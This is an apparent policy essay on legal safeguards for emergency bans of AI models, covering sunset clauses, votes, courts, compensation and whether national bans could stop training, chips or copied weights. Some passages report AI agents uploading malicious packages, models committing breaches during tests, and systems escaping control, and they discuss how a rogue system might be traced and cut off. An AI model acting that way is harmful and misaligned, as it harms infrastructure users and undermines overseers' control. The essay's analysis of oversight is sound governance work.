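### Sunsets and votes after the fact

The US National Emergencies Act of 1976 gives emergencies an expiry date and Congress a role, but neither safeguard has worked well. A president can renew an emergency each year by notice alone, so many have lasted. Rozenshtein counts more than 40 still running, including one declared by President Carter.

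The National Emergencies Act originally let Congress end an emergency without the president's agreement. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled this kind of power unconstitutional, so Congress now has to pass a resolution that the president can veto. The Act also requires each House to consider every six months whether an emergency should continue, but Congress ignored this requirement for decades.

The weakness became obvious in 2019, when Trump declared an emergency to pay for a wall on the Mexican border. The House voted 245 to 182 to end it, and the Senate voted 59 to 41. Trump vetoed the resolution, the House fell short of the two-thirds majority needed to override him, and the emergency continued. Under Ackerman's scheme it would have ended, because the president would have needed Congress to vote to continue it.

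A majority can also protect a president of its own party by disabling the procedure. In March 2025, the House's Republican leaders faced a possible vote on the emergency behind Trump's tariffs on Canada, Mexico and China. The House adopted a rule that no remaining day of the session would count as a calendar day toward the deadline for a vote, so the deadline never arrived.

Britain's made affirmative procedure has the better default, since an order lapses unless Parliament approves it. The government proposed a 28-day version for urgent regulations under the cybersecurity bill, but the amendment states explicitly that expiry doesn't prevent the minister from making new regulations. Parliament would also vote only on the rules about who can receive a direction, not on the directions themselves, and once approved, the regulations would have no further expiry date.

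Votes held after a measure takes effect come too late to prevent the first harm, and members may find it awkward to undo measures the country has adapted to. Ministers made England's first lockdown regulations on 26 March 2020, and the Commons approved them 39 days later, on 4 May. Timely approval doesn't prevent arbitrary use either, since both Houses approved the order against Bank Mellat on time and it was still arbitrary.

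#### Powers that let ministers rewrite the safeguards

A later vote is an even weaker check when the original power has few limits. In March 2026 the House of Lords debated whether to let a minister amend the Online Safety Act, which regulates harmful material on the internet, to reduce the risks from illegal AI-generated content. Lord Hanson, speaking for the government, said the power was broad because AI moves too fast for fixed categories. Ministers would consult first, and both Houses would have to approve the changes. Baroness Kidron objected that "one person in one department" could now undo eight years of parliamentary work (de Wolfe, *Lords vote will make it illegal to supply AI chatbots*).

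Peers approved the minister's power by 83 votes to 64. More than twice as many members had voted earlier in the debate on Kidron's proposal to criminalise the supply of certain dangerous chatbots, which passed by 203 to 148. Hanson's argument about speed is fair, and his objection that Kidron's offence required no intent or knowledge is serious. But approval by both Houses is less protection than it sounds, because they rarely reject regulations.

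The cybersecurity bill went further by letting the minister change some of the controls on ministerial power. One provision would let the Secretary of State make regulations changing how much consultation and parliamentary scrutiny a code of practice needs. Another would let ministers change what their own reports on the law must cover. The *7th Report* (2026) of the Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee, the Lords committee that examines such clauses, addressed both provisions in July. In response, Lord Clement-Jones tabled amendments to delete them.

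These clauses deal with paperwork, and ministers might have wanted them only to correct details without a new act. In an emergency statute, a similar clause could let a minister extend a 28-day limit to a year. Parliament should therefore ensure that regulations cannot change the time limits, the votes or the right to go to court.

### Courts and secret evidence

Judges can suspend an unlawful order quickly, but a final ruling takes much longer. Anthropic got its first injunction after 27 days. The final judgments took 181 days in California and 206 in Washington, counting from the orders at issue in each case. A 28-day ban would almost always expire before a court issued a final ruling. The first hearing therefore matters most, and a statute could require one within a week.

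National security evidence makes such hearings harder. British courts can use a closed procedure, in which the judge sees secret material that the company and its lawyers don't. A special advocate with security clearance argues for the company, but normally can't discuss the secret material with it. This is better than no hearing, but an advocate who can't ask the company's engineers whether a claim about their model is true may miss the kind of mistake that the Pentagon made.

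Governments may also claim secrecy when they don't need it. The Supreme Court sat in secret for part of the Bank Mellat case at the Treasury's request, and the judges said afterwards that the secret material had made no difference. In California the government publicly filed its whole record on Anthropic, although it had argued that the law let it limit disclosure.

Lord Clement-Jones proposed a full appeal to a British tribunal, following a recommendation from the Lords Constitution Committee. The tribunal would decide whether the minister was right, whereas a court conducting an ordinary judicial review mainly considers whether the decision was lawful. The tribunal would use special advocates, and the company wouldn't have to pay a fine until the appeal ended. But a company could appeal only against a finding that it had broken the rules and the resulting fine, so it would have to disobey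 the minister's direction to get this fuller hearing.

American judges have been fairly clear that the government must warn a targeted organisation, show it the unclassified evidence and let it reply in writing, unless there is a specific need for urgency. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gave the example of a suspected terrorist group that would move its money if warned. In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit applied the same rule to Hesai, a Chinese company that the Pentagon had put on a public list of military-linked firms.

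These rights would offer much less protection against a class-wide ban. In *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), the Supreme Court held that a rule affecting many people doesn't require a hearing for each of them. A government that wanted to avoid Anthropic's arguments about notice could therefore write its order in general terms, even if the class contained only four companies. A statute could prevent this by giving a right of reply to any company that can show it belongs to a very small class.

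### Paying for a mistake

Compensation makes a government bear some of the cost of its mistakes and helps small firms survive them. It doesn't delay an order, because the government pays afterwards. Ackerman wanted the government to pay innocent people it had detained in an emergency, partly to give officials a reason to be careful.

Compensation claims over AI orders could be very large. Anthropic estimated that the orders of February and March would have cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. After winning its case, Bank Mellat claimed more than £1 billion from the British government, which settled in 2019 for an undisclosed amount. A minister facing a claim that large might hesitate to sign even a justified order. But taxpayers would pay the compensation ten years later, when the minister had probably left office, so the deterrent might be weaker than it seems.

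A narrower rule would avoid some of this. The government could compensate companies only if the minister had ignored the evidence available at the time, or had kept the ban after the technical body reported that the danger was over. Companies would then bear the losses from an honest mistake for a few weeks, which would be hard on small firms. A fixed payment could cover those firms' wages for the first 28 days without requiring them to prove fault.

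### A timetable for one order

The timetable below combines these safeguards for a class-wide ban in Britain. The order takes effect when signed, so only the work on day 0 can delay it.

| Day | What happens | Which safeguard acts | If it doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The minister publishes the order with the evidence, the reasons, the alternatives rejected and the changes that would end the ban. Secret evidence goes to the Intelligence and Security Committee | Evidential test, written reasons, proportionality | The order has no legal force |
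| 2 | An independent technical body publishes its opinion on the danger and the definition | Technical advice | The minister must explain the gap to Parliament before the vote |
| 7 | Both Houses vote, by simple majority. A judge holds a first hearing, with a special advocate if necessary, and can suspend the order | Legislative approval, court review | Without both votes, the order lapses |
| 28 | The order ends unless the minister shows fresh evidence and wins 60% of the votes in each House. Later renewals also last 28 days and need 70% | Sunset, rising majorities | The order lapses |
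| 180 | The order ends for good, and only an act of Parliament can continue the ban. A tribunal starts to hear claims for payment | Final sunset, compensation | The ban ends anyway |

Such a timetable would have helped in the Anthropic case, although the orders there targeted one company. Hegseth would have had nothing valid to publish on 27 February, because his department hadn't yet written its memo. If he had waited for the memo of 2 March, the technical body could have corrected the memo's main claim by 4 March. A judge would have heard the company by 9 March, more than two weeks before Lin's first injunction.

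Completing the paperwork before issuing an order would delay an honest minister by perhaps half a day. That delay matters when a developer is about to publish model weights, so a statute could allow a 24-hour order with the paperwork to follow, as American export officials do when they give notice orally. The statute would have to forbid a second 24-hour order on the same facts.

The timetable would work least well when one party controls both Houses and the judges defer. A loyal majority would approve the order on day 7, and a party as large as Labour was in 2024 could approve the first renewal in the Commons with only its own votes. The 70% vote on day 56 would then be the first real political obstacle. A minister might try to avoid it by letting the order lapse and signing another with a slightly different definition, so the statute should treat a new order as a renewal if it is based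 on substantially the same danger.

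## Would a national ban stop the activity?

Even a well-drafted ban achieves little if the banned work moves to another country. The British government gave this reason on 11 September 2026, when it rejected Lord Clement-Jones's proposal for a power to shut down a malfunctioning model. According to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack by rogue AI* (2026), a spokesperson said that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models in the UK would not stop people from developing or misusing them elsewhere. TechRadar's *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* reports that the Cabinet Office gave the BBC the same answer.

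Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said that switching off a model in an emergency would "do little to protect you", because systems built in the United States would overwhelm Britain anyway. The news site Arab48 reports that he still thinks it is better to have shutdown powers than not, but wants British politicians to concentrate on persuading the United States to slow AI development.

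Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, makes a similar objection to the AI Kill Switch Act. "American law does not govern Chinese systems," he says in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, so the bill could put American developers at a disadvantage. He compares AI with drones, where the United States required years of approvals while China regulated more loosely and came to dominate the market. The comparison fits licensing better than an emergency power, because drone companies needed permission for their ordinary business, whereas the bill would let AI companies operate freely until an incident. The comparison would be closer if officials kept renewing an emergency ban.

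The British refusal also conflates stopping a model that is already doing damage, which is what Clement-Jones wanted, with stopping everyone in the world from building a dangerous system, which a country of Britain's size can't do. If a model in a London data centre is attacking hospitals, switching it off stops that attack even if somebody in Texas has a copy. How long the hospitals stay safe depends on how quickly the attacker can start again on foreign machines.

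### What the supporters reply

Supporters of these powers mostly present them as a last resort. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes Sobel's clause as a power for "AI security and operational emergencies". Lieu argues that society is "moving from AI that answers questions to AI that takes actions", so the government needs clear authority to shut down a system that has escaped control. Clement-Jones told the Lords that British security services and regulators have no "specific agile statutory mechanism" to compel a shutdown. The qualifier "specific" is needed because ministers could already order a shutdown under the Civil Contingencies Act in a grave enough emergency.

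Supporters of the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill respond to concerns about foreign development by arguing that a national law can lead to international ones. Figueiredo (2026) reports that the bill was meant as a first step toward international rules, and that the government would not support it. Miotti of ControlAI had already co-written *A Narrow Path* (2024), a plan that combines national licensing with a treaty to prevent superintelligence for two decades. So ControlAI doesn't claim that a British ban would be enough.

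Whether other countries would follow a ban depends a good deal on who goes first. The Dutch restricted exports of chipmaking machines less than a year after the American rule of October 2022, but Washington had pressed them to do it and had leverage over them. Britain has less leverage over other governments. A British ban could still give them a tested legal text and evidence about how companies respond, which would be useful but much less effective than pressure.

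### Which activities officials could find

New chips are the easiest to control because a few companies design them and a few factories make them. Officials can restrict most of the future supply through those companies, without searching for individual buyers. Chips already in use are harder to control, although a large training run needs so many in one place that it is difficult to hide.

The table gives rough figures for H100 chips running at 40% of their top speed. It assumes each chip uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and other equipment.

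| Operations in the training run | Chips needed to finish in 100 days | Electricity for those chips | Chips needed to finish in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 29,000 | 40 megawatts | 7,900 |
| 10^25 | 2,900 | 4 megawatts | 790 |
| 10^24 | 290 | 0.4 megawatts | 79 |

A new site that draws 40 megawatts needs a large grid connection, so the electricity company will know about it. A site that draws 4 megawatts could be a medium-sized factory, and 0.4 megawatts would hardly stand out in a large office building. Better algorithms also make runs harder to find. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the developer in the first row would need only about 3,000 chips after two years. A developer can also use fewer chips for longer, although a run that takes a year gives officials more time to find it.

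Cloud providers can identify their customers at least well enough to bill them, and can cut them off. But a customer may rent through a shell company or divide its work among several providers. Splitting a single training run among providers is difficult because the chips have to exchange results constantly and connections between distant sites are slow. Running separate, smaller experiments on different providers is much easier.

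Rented foreign computing is a bigger gap in a national ban for most countries. A British company that can't train a model at home could rent chips in another country without moving any staff. Parliament could make this an offence for British companies and citizens, but investigators would need the foreign provider's records. The American rule on remote access addresses this by putting the duty on whoever supplies the computing. This works for the United States because American companies design most of the chips that foreign data centres want, but a British minister could not impose the same duty on a data centre in Malaysia.

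Copied weights are the hardest to control. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. That fits on a portable drive and downloads in a little over two hours on a fast office connection. A ban on running the model after its release would therefore mainly affect people who obey the law or use a commercial data centre.

Officials also have to notice that something is wrong. In May 2026 somebody uploaded more than 2,000 malicious packages to RubyGems, a public library of software. Researchers attributed them to a swarm of OpenAI agents, according to TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, an opinion piece by an executive at the software company ThoughtSpot. He argues that no shutdown power would have prevented this or the breaches that Anthropic's models committed during tests, because the causes were badly configured systems that nobody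 had fully mapped. He is probably right about those cases, although a class-wide ban on hacking tests with a live internet connection might have prevented some of them if somebody had seen the danger beforehand.

### Which technical capacities exist now

In July 2025 Barnett and colleagues rated 35 measures that governments might use to halt dangerous AI. They found that 15 faced no technological hurdle and 12 needed significant effort. The other eight got the lowest rating, which was for ideas without a working prototype. The table gives examples.

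| What officials would need to do | No technological hurdle | Significant effort needed | No working prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the chips | Track shipments; inspect data centres | Gather AI chips in declared data centres | Build chips that securely report their own location |
| Limit new chips | Spot new factories; prove that a factory has shut | Control machines and materials; inspect factories | Verify that new chips contain built-in controls |
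| Control how people use chips | Set compute thresholds; restrict work at the data centre | Decide which data centres to watch | Monitor work through software or built-in controls; monitor home computers |
| Keep models from spreading | Limit open release; restrict access to chosen users | Protect weights and methods from theft | Make models that run only on certain hardware, or that nobody can retrain |

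The paper's judgements are preliminary, and some of the technology may have improved since. But the pattern makes sense. Governments could count chips and inspect buildings with methods regulators already use in other industries. They would find it much harder to check remotely what a chip is computing, or to control a model that has already left the data centre.

A high rating means only that the technology is not an obstacle. Inspecting data centres also requires a legal right of entry, trained inspectors and a list of sites. Britain's cybersecurity bill would regulate data centres, but it was not yet law at the start of December 2026, and the government would need more than the bill to find out what each customer was training.

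Britain's AI Security Institute is a capable testing body, but it depends on companies for access. According to LBC, the Financial Times reported in September that Anthropic had withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the Institute and given it only to vetted American organisations. IT Pro reports that by October the Institute had regained access to major American models before their release. A British minister deciding on a ban could therefore lose the best source of technical evidence because of a decision made in California or Washington.

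In an appendix on emergencies, Barnett and colleagues say they think shutting down a rogue system is technically fairly simple if it is running only in data centres. Officials could trace it through its internet address. Cloud providers, online banks and freelance-work websites could demand proof that a customer is human, so that the system could not easily acquire more computing or money. If it has spread to personal computers, a shutdown may be impossible. The last resorts they list for further research include cutting off parts of the electricity grid and using weapons that disable electronics over a wide area. These would do a lot of damage, which is a good argument for an order that can take effect while the system is still confined to data centres.

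### How much could each country stop?

The United States could stop more of the activity than any other country. When the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5, Anthropic switched it off in every country that evening. The AI Kill Switch Act would have a similar reach for any large American company that runs its model on its own machines. Thierer's objection is still partly right, because the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same security flaws as Fable 5, and no American order could withdraw copies of Kimi K2.7.

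If a ban stopped every American developer, Epoch AI's estimate of the gap between American and Chinese models suggests that a Chinese developer might reach the same level about seven months later. Catching up could take longer if Chinese companies rely heavily on copying abilities from American models, or less time if American researchers and methods moved abroad.

The same estimate helps assess Thierer's worry about competition. A 28-day ban would use up about an eighth of a seven-month lead, and a year-long ban all of it. A short ban would therefore do fairly little competitive harm, provided it isn't extended. The harm would be smaller still if the ban covered only one dangerous kind of work and developers could continue with the rest.

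The Netherlands has unusual power over chips because ASML is the only company that makes the machines needed for the most advanced ones. A Dutch export ban could slow the building of new factories everywhere. But a chipmaker has to install and adjust a new machine before using it, and each batch of chips then takes months to make, so the ban would probably take a year or more to affect the supply. The ban wouldn't stop a model that already exists. The Dutch would face retaliation, as they did over Nexperia, and ASML depends on American components, so Washington can influence how long the Dutch can maintain their own policy.

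Britain has more influence over development than the government's statement suggests, because Google DeepMind, one of the leading developers, has its headquarters in London. A British ban could stop its researchers from doing a listed kind of work there. Google could move the project to California, but some researchers would not want to move, and the disruption might delay the project by months. Kanishka Narayan has said that much of the technology that will shape Britain's economy and national security "is being developed outside this country", and a British minister has little control over that part. The minister could tell British hospitals to stop using a foreign model, or tell internet providers to block it, though users could get around the block.

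A country with no chip industry and no frontier developer, such as New Zealand, could do less still. It could keep a dangerous model out of its own electricity network and forbid its data centres to host banned training. This would hardly affect AI development worldwide today. It would matter more if the United States and China had both banned the work, because a developer that wanted to move would need a country that allowed it.

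| Country | Effect on training | Effect on chips | Effect on models in use | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Stops most leading developers | Limits most new AI chips | Can switch off American-hosted models worldwide | Chinese developers and published weights |
| Netherlands | Little direct effect | Slows new factories after a year or more | Mostly domestic | Chips and models that already exist |
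| United Kingdom | Stops listed work in London and in British data centres | Little | Mostly domestic | Foreign data centres |
| Neither chips nor developers | Denies developers a refuge | None | Mostly domestic | Nearly all development |

The "elsewhere" objection is therefore strong against a British ban meant to prevent superintelligence, but fairly weak against an American one. It is also weak against a ban meant to protect a country's own infrastructure, as long as the dangerous system is running in that country or the ban requires the infrastructure's owners to disconnect it.

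### What happens to people who rely on a banned model?

The suspension of Fable 5 gives the best evidence of how a ban disrupts users. Anthropic said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people, but it had been available for only three days, so few customers could have come to depend on its new abilities. Most could also go back to an older model, such as Opus 4.8, because all of Anthropic's other models stayed online.

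A class-wide ban could be much harder on users because it might also remove the substitutes. For example, a ban on every model able to find the flaws in Amazon's report would also have removed Opus 4.8. Anthropic complained that applying the same standard to the whole industry would essentially halt all new model releases. The company had an interest in saying so, but the overlap between models makes the complaint plausible.

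If a hospital lost a model that drafts letters, staff could write the letters themselves and lose some time. If the model sorts urgent scans from routine ones, a sudden shutdown could delay treatment, especially at night. A bank might be able to close its chatbot for a month, but if the same model checks payments for fraud, the bank would have to choose between slower payments and more fraud. Cyber defenders have the least time to adapt, since attackers may keep using whatever model they already have.

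Many organisations may not know how a ban would affect them. The ThoughtSpot executive points out that a large company may run thousands of models and automated services from different suppliers, and an application in a Frankfurt data centre may rely on a model hosted in another country. A minister could stop many harmless services by closing a data centre, or break services that use a model without naming it by banning that model. The executive suggests revoking one system's access without affecting anything else. An individual direction can do that only if someone has kept track of which credentials and connections the system uses.

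Switching suppliers isn't always realistic either. Westminster Brief reported that one speaker in a January 2026 House of Lords debate warned that critical industries and sensitive government departments "cannot credibly switch suppliers" because they had tied themselves so closely to American companies. The speaker was arguing for less dependence on foreign technology and may have exaggerated, but the warning applies as much to a British ban on an American model as to an American decision to withdraw it.

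NEPIC's *Kill switches in artificial intelligence* treats a sudden loss of access as a growing business risk. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises developers and customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality, a check that Anthropic lacked in June.

A practical fallback for a hospital or bank would include:

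- an older model that falls outside the likely banned class, which staff have tested on the same work;
- a copy of that model on the organisation's own machines, or a contract with a second supplier;
- a list of tasks that staff can do by hand, with enough people to do them;
- a rehearsal at least once a year.

The order could also limit the damage by exempting named essential services, such as hospitals, for a few days, or by letting them apply for quick licences. Each exemption leaves the dangerous model running somewhere. This is a small risk if the danger is that strangers might misuse the model, because only hospital staff would be using it. But if the danger is that the model itself will attack other computers, even a hospital shouldn't keep running it.

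The more a country depends on the models, the stronger the evidence a minister should also want before banning them. If hospitals and banks relied on the banned models so much that a mistaken 28-day ban cost £100 million a day instead of £20 million, the break-even probability would rise from about 3% to about 13%. Fallbacks reduce that cost, so a government that wants to be able to use an emergency power has a reason to require them beforehand.

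The shutdown equipment adds a smaller risk. According to Reason, American politicians abandoned a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch" partly because central control could create a single point of failure. A hacker or careless official with control of a national AI switch could cut off hospitals that had done nothing wrong. Separate switches at each company would be slower to use but harder to abuse all at once.

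Smith cites figures from the Centre for the Governance of AI showing that 7% of model releases were delayed in the UK and 11% in the European Union. None of those models had been banned, and companies launched the great majority on time despite ordinary rules and legal uncertainty. If companies feared an arbitrary order, an emergency power might add to the delays even if no minister ever used it. But the figures don't measure what a hospital would lose if a model it already uses suddenly became unavailable.

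### Could several countries stop at once?

A joint halt would answer the British government's objection, because developers would have fewer places to move to. The government has moved toward international action. In January 2026 a junior technology minister, Liz Lloyd, dismissed a call in the Lords for an international moratorium on superintelligence. Hersey (2026) reports that she said Britain could best protect itself by becoming a leader in developing and deploying AI.

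By 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, had warned a parliamentary committee about AI systems that could build their successors without human control. He cited a letter in which the AI Security Institute said that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though the Institute was highly uncertain. Burnham wants the G20 group of large economies to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's presidency in 2027. The four principles in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* are that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, that developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents, that independent experts can check their work, and that the public can trust AI to do good.

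None of the four is a halt, but independent checks and quick reports would still give governments some of the information they need to agree on one. The leaders' summit isn't until November 2027, and Burnham accepted that the world couldn't wait that long to act, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

Barnett and colleagues compare several plans that go further. In their "Last-minute Wake-up" plan, governments act only after AI has done substantial harm. They shut down the immediate danger, then set up worldwide monitoring of computing. This is probably the most realistic plan politically, but governments would have to build much of the monitoring system during a crisis. *Keep the Future Human*, by Anthony Aguirre, relies on controls inside chips to limit the computing that goes into each AI system. Barnett and colleagues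 gave such hardware their lowest readiness rating.

A moratorium on new AI chips needs less new technology. Inspectors could use satellite images and electricity records to confirm that a factory had stopped, without seeing anyone's code. But existing chips would keep working, so the moratorium's effect would depend heavily on when it started. Barnett and colleagues cite an April 2025 forecast that the amount of AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years, or roughly threefold a year. If that is right, starting a year later would leave about three times as much computing power in the world.

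*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes that states deter each other from building destabilising AI by threatening to sabotage such projects. The plan doesn't require rivals to trust one another and could work without inspectors or a treaty, but a government might attack a harmless data centre by mistake, and the owner's government might retaliate.

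A halt is easiest to verify when it is total, because an inspector can see that a data centre has no power. But a total halt would switch off the models that hospitals and banks use. Governments that wanted to stop training but keep those services would have to check what the chips were doing. One compromise is to limit the fast connections between machines, which large training runs need far more than most finished models do. Barnett and colleagues think such data-centre controls are already feasible. Inspectors could check the cables and switches without reading a company's secrets.

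Undeclared chips would remain a weak point. If the central estimate of 140,000 AI chips smuggled into China in 2024 is right, those chips could have supplied seven runs the size of the hypothetical secret one. An agreement would therefore need shipping records going back several years, which would become harder to compile with each year of unrecorded sales. Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies could help find chips missing from the records.

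National emergency powers could make a joint halt faster. Each legislature could let its minister sign an order that takes effect only when named countries have issued matching ones. No country would then fall behind the others by signing first, and each ban could lapse automatically if another signatory withdrew. The ministers would need to share evidence quickly, including with rivals. But Telecompaper reports that the British government wants to restrict international information sharing under its cybersecurity bill to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, so a halt that included China would need a separate channel.
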